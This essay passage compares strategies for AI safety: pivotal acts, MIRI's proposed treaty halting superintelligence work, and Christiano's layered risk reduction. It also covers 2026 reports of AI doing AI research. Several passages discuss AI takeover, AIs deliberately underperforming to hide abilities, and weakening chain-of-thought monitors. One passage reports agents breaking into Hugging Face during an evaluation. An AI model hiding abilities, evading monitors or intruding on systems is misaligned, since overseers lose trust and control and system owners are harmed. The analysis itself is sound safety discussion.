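*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a much more specific proposal. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the paper in 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

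The United States and China would lead a coalition and would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

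The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to build into them.

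The agreement also bans some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

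If a country refuses, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, after which members could "escalate to other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. So the proposal answers Yudkowsky's questions about who monitors, who enforces and against whom, but it is rather vague about the last resort.

Whether this is a pivotal process depends partly on how one counts actors. Under the proposal, many governments and agencies would carry out separate parts of it, in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. That fits Critch's description well. But two states would hold most of the power at the start, and a country facing their sanctions or sabotage might see little difference between a pivotal process and a pivotal act. The agreement does remove some of the fear that worried Critch, at least for members, because they can check what the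 others are doing.

The agreement would be pivotal only if it lasted long enough for people to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they warn that secret state projects or countries outside the agreement could defeat it. They also say that the political will doesn't yet exist, so it remains a detailed plan that nobody has started to carry out.

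### Yudkowsky's turn to a halt

Yudkowsky himself had called for a worldwide halt in March 2023, in the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a response to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He wanted a limit on the computing power used for training, tracking of GPUs, and multinational agreements backed by force if necessary.

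This is consistent with point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, which makes an exception for a complete worldwide stop in hardware and software progress. Scher and colleagues likewise expect little from restraint by the leading actors alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Their plan doesn't quite meet the exception, though, because it would let factories keep making AI chips and rely on monitoring the chips instead of ending hardware progress.

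A halt doesn't conflict with point 7 either, since governments could impose one without help from AI. It is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's reason for needing a pivotal act, which was that the other actors don't want to stop and are too strong for anyone to make them. He may be calling for a halt while still thinking it unlikely. But if enough governments could come to want one, then people can change the opposition he treated as fixed in 2022.

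Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, and that would take far more intrusive monitoring. The demonstrations most likely to persuade governments may therefore come after a halt has become much harder to enforce.

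## Christiano's response: risk can fall without a decisive act

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, replied to Yudkowsky on 19 June 2022, two weeks after *AGI Ruin*. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argues that no single act has to be pivotal, because many smaller uses of AI could together reduce the risk enough. He doesn't name a pivotal weak act that Yudkowsky had overlooked.

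### What Christiano grants

Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He thinks such AI could come soon, and doubts that people will agree about the danger beforehand. Once AI has a large effect, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, perhaps months. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

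He also agrees that a ban is hard to achieve. Countries have often failed at this kind of coordination, even when the stakes were clear and the pressure to defect was much smaller. The market won't force companies to solve alignment in time either, since they can probably build valuable products without it. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the period before any AI can overpower everyone, and about what people can do with AI during it.

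### Three ways to shrink the danger

Christiano lists three ways aligned AI could reduce the risk from unaligned AI. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

In physics, free energy is energy available to do work. Here it means roughly the opportunities nobody has taken yet, such as profitable work nobody is doing, computers nobody has secured and technologies nobody has invented. An AI that escaped into today's world would find plenty of them. If aligned AIs had already taken most of them, a new AI of similar ability would have much less room to grow.

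This only works if aligned AI is about as capable as unaligned AI, which Christiano calls "competitive" alignment. In a discussion with Bensinger, he said he wanted AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries well enough for people to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. An AI that can manage a military is not weak enough to be safe without alignment. Christiano's plan is therefore compatible with point 7, but he rejects the need for a pivotal act.

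Bensinger thought that even if people could align systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, they would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, because attackers have the advantage. Christiano replied that five years is a very long time once machines do most of the thinking. He expected society to spend it developing defences against particular dangerous technologies and restricting access to them by law and treaty. Society might eventually need a strong world government, but he didn't think people needed to work that out now. His reply makes the deadline less alarming, but it doesn't show that defenders would win, because attackers would also have machines thinking for them.

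Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. A lab that could forcibly restrict everyone's access to powerful computers would have a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to impose its will on everyone else. It could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano admits that restricting computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

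### How small reductions add up

An invented example shows how Christiano could be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some AI destroys the world. The chance of surviving 20 years is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. Now suppose people introduce up to five independent measures, each of which halves the yearly risk.

| Measures in place | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
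| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.3125% | 94% |

No single measure adds more than 25 percentage points, but together they turn probable extinction into probable survival.

The result is very different if the underlying risk doubles every year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. Five halvings cancel five doublings, so the same measures only delay this sequence by five years. The yearly risk is back at 10% in the sixth year and reaches 80% in the ninth. The chance of surviving to the end of the ninth year is about 8%.

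Yudkowsky's point 4 describes a risk of this second kind, since more and more developers become able to build a lethal AI with less and less computing power. He therefore wants an act that stops this growth. Christiano can reply that the number of measures needn't stay at five. If each year people added another measure that halved the risk, the risk would stop growing, and he expects AI to speed up work on defences as well as on dangerous technology. So they disagree largely about whether defences can improve as fast as the danger grows.

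The example also assumes that the measures fail independently. If several monitoring systems rely on reading an AI's written reasoning, an AI that stops writing its reasoning down will defeat them all at once.

### Layers or decisive events

Bensinger had a similar argument with a commenter under Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The commenter, who wanted to drop the term, pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down. But most of a plant's safety comes from other kinds of intervention, and the commenter expected the same of AI.

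The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years. Bensinger thought this argument was weak, because AGI is a new kind of event and the history of other complex systems is little guide to it. He saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. He thought people who leave their plans vague feel more hopeful only because they haven't had to face the difficulties.

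The commenter answered that such a path could still change direction gradually, with no event that anyone would recognise as important at the time. For example, developers might find that aligned systems perform better, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment, though perhaps not a strong enough one. The commenter also complained that Yudkowsky and Bensinger keep treating continuous quantities as categories. They first divide AIs into "strong" systems that can perform pivotal acts and "weak" ones that can't, a division point 7 depends on, and then sort safety tools by which kind they work on.

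Bensinger's demand for a concrete ending is still reasonable. Another participant in the thread said that many helpful-sounding plans would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. The five measures in the example would not end it either. At a constant risk of 0.3125% a year, the cumulative chance of disaster reaches one half after about 220 years. That is much better than where humanity started, but somebody would have to use the time to remove the remaining risk.

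Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's post in December 2023, shares some of his dislike of "pivotal act". As a compromise, she prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defence against unaligned AI. The phrase leaves open whether the defence is one act or many. It also makes clear that somebody has to align an AI capable enough to be part of it, so Kosoy's version, like Christiano's, doesn't avoid the alignment problem.

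Others doubt that layers would hold even if people solved alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that AGI could spread until somebody malicious controls one. It expresses the hope that whoever gets AGI first will declare a global moratorium and use the AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, which would be a pivotal act by a strong AI. It adds that Steven Byrnes, who wrote the 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different route.

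*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends layering imperfect defences so that one layer can stop what another misses. But it also notes that attackers, unlike defenders, don't have to obey the law. If an attacking AI wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, it can break all the other defences. The post concludes that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

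### Is AI useful before it is dangerous?

Christiano expects AI to do much of the work of building these layers before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks AI will be suggesting ideas, finding flaws in them and proposing fixes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expects it to be able to greatly accelerate alignment research too. He thinks this undermines Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI improves itself to a lethal level before it is much use for anything else, though he doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

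Part of Christiano's reasoning is that developers reward AIs for doing impressive things, so training tends to select against an AI that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design nanotechnology. Kosoy objects that this depends on the training, because an AI that learns in a field with plenty of data could deliberately fail when people apply it to a field with little.

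In a discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo suggested "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can" as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong one to start with. He said that designing nanosystems would already be lethally dangerous, but that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which are both more dangerous. If people could align an AI well enough for that, he argued, it would make more sense to use a less thoroughly aligned AI for some other pivotal act first.

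Ngo replied that alignment research is an intellectual problem, and that answering questions is different from pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He allowed that an AGI as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, could probably produce some outputs without destroying the world, but he was more worried about one as clever as Einstein. Ngo argued that evolution barely optimised human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an Einstein-level scientist than an AI equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted this in a broad sense, but otherwise replied as he had about theorem proving.

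Yudkowsky's answer is strongest against proposals for one AI to solve the whole problem by itself. Christiano relies on many partial contributions, most of which people could use without giving one AI a detailed understanding of both AI design and human psychology. But these contributions become more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, so researchers always have an incentive to move toward the abilities Yudkowsky fears.

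The time available for this work depends on how progress speeds up. Christiano has modelled it with a curve in which the growth rate is proportional to the square of the current level:

dx/dt = kx²

Here x is the level of AI capability and k is a constant. Growth is smooth, but x becomes infinite after a finite time, and the time remaining is always 1/(kx). Kosoy suggests combining two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself as well as possible. Capability doesn't jump when the second curve overtakes the first, but its growth rate can. If k is ten times larger on the second curve, ten remaining years become one. People could then have useful AI for years and still have far less time left than they expected.

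### Checking work and producing it

People also have to know whether the AI's contributions are good. Yudkowsky argues that humans couldn't check alignment research from a powerful AI. Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check work than to produce it. Kosoy generally agrees with him but doubts that any method based on checking can be made foolproof.

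This advantage would be greatest for a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but alignment research has nothing comparable. One idea associated with Christiano is to split a task into small steps that human overseers check separately, which gives the AI fewer ways to mislead each overseer. Kosoy thinks this relies too much on the analogy with formal proofs. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may need to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which nobody can learn from one small piece.

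Christiano himself lists similar problems. An AI trained to get high scores from human judges will eventually learn the judges' mistakes, and people cannot recognise the consequences of some bad actions for many years. In alignment too, checking work is probably easier than producing it, but a bad alignment method may pass every test people can run before they rely on it.

### AI research in 2026

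Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. Its report *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the figure, along with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power.

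Claude's judgment about what to do next has improved too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

These systems have not yet clearly reached the doubling that Christiano wrote about. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed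 much of the change to help from AI. That estimate compares Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, not with its pace without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate very well.

The evidence so far supports Christiano's ordering. AI is doing a substantial share of AI research, including much of the coding that Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than nanotechnology, and it hasn't caused a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI able to solve alignment, and today's models may be well short of that. They have also already done harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is consistent with a period in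 which AI is both useful and somewhat dangerous, but we can't tell from it how long that period will last.

### Faster AI research is not the same as faster alignment

Anthropic's 26% covers all AI research and development, so alignment work may be speeding up by more or less than the rest. Kosoy expected less, because developers can train an AI on a task more easily when they can specify what counts as success, and success may be much easier to specify for AI capabilities than for alignment. So it is a little worrying that METR found the doubled pace on well-specified tasks.

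Suppose, again as an illustration, that at today's speed dangerous AI is ten years of research away and a good enough solution to alignment is twelve. If AI doubles the speed of both, they will take five and six years, and alignment will still come too late. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than 1.2 times as much as capabilities research. Christiano told a critic that his position doesn't require AI to help alignment more than it helps capabilities. But an equal speed-up is enough only if alignment was already going to be ready in time.

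Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward safety work that may produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Meanwhile, an older safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

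Anthropic doesn't seem confident that safety work will keep up unaided. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that one of the company's greatest uncertainties is whether people can still solve alignment if AI comes to improve itself at a speed limited only by computing power. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Pausing releases doesn't by itself stop a company from using stronger models in its own research.

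Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more direct way to keep the two kinds of research in step. Each lab would set limits on its models' capability and promise not to cross the next one until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could make its models much better at AI research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.
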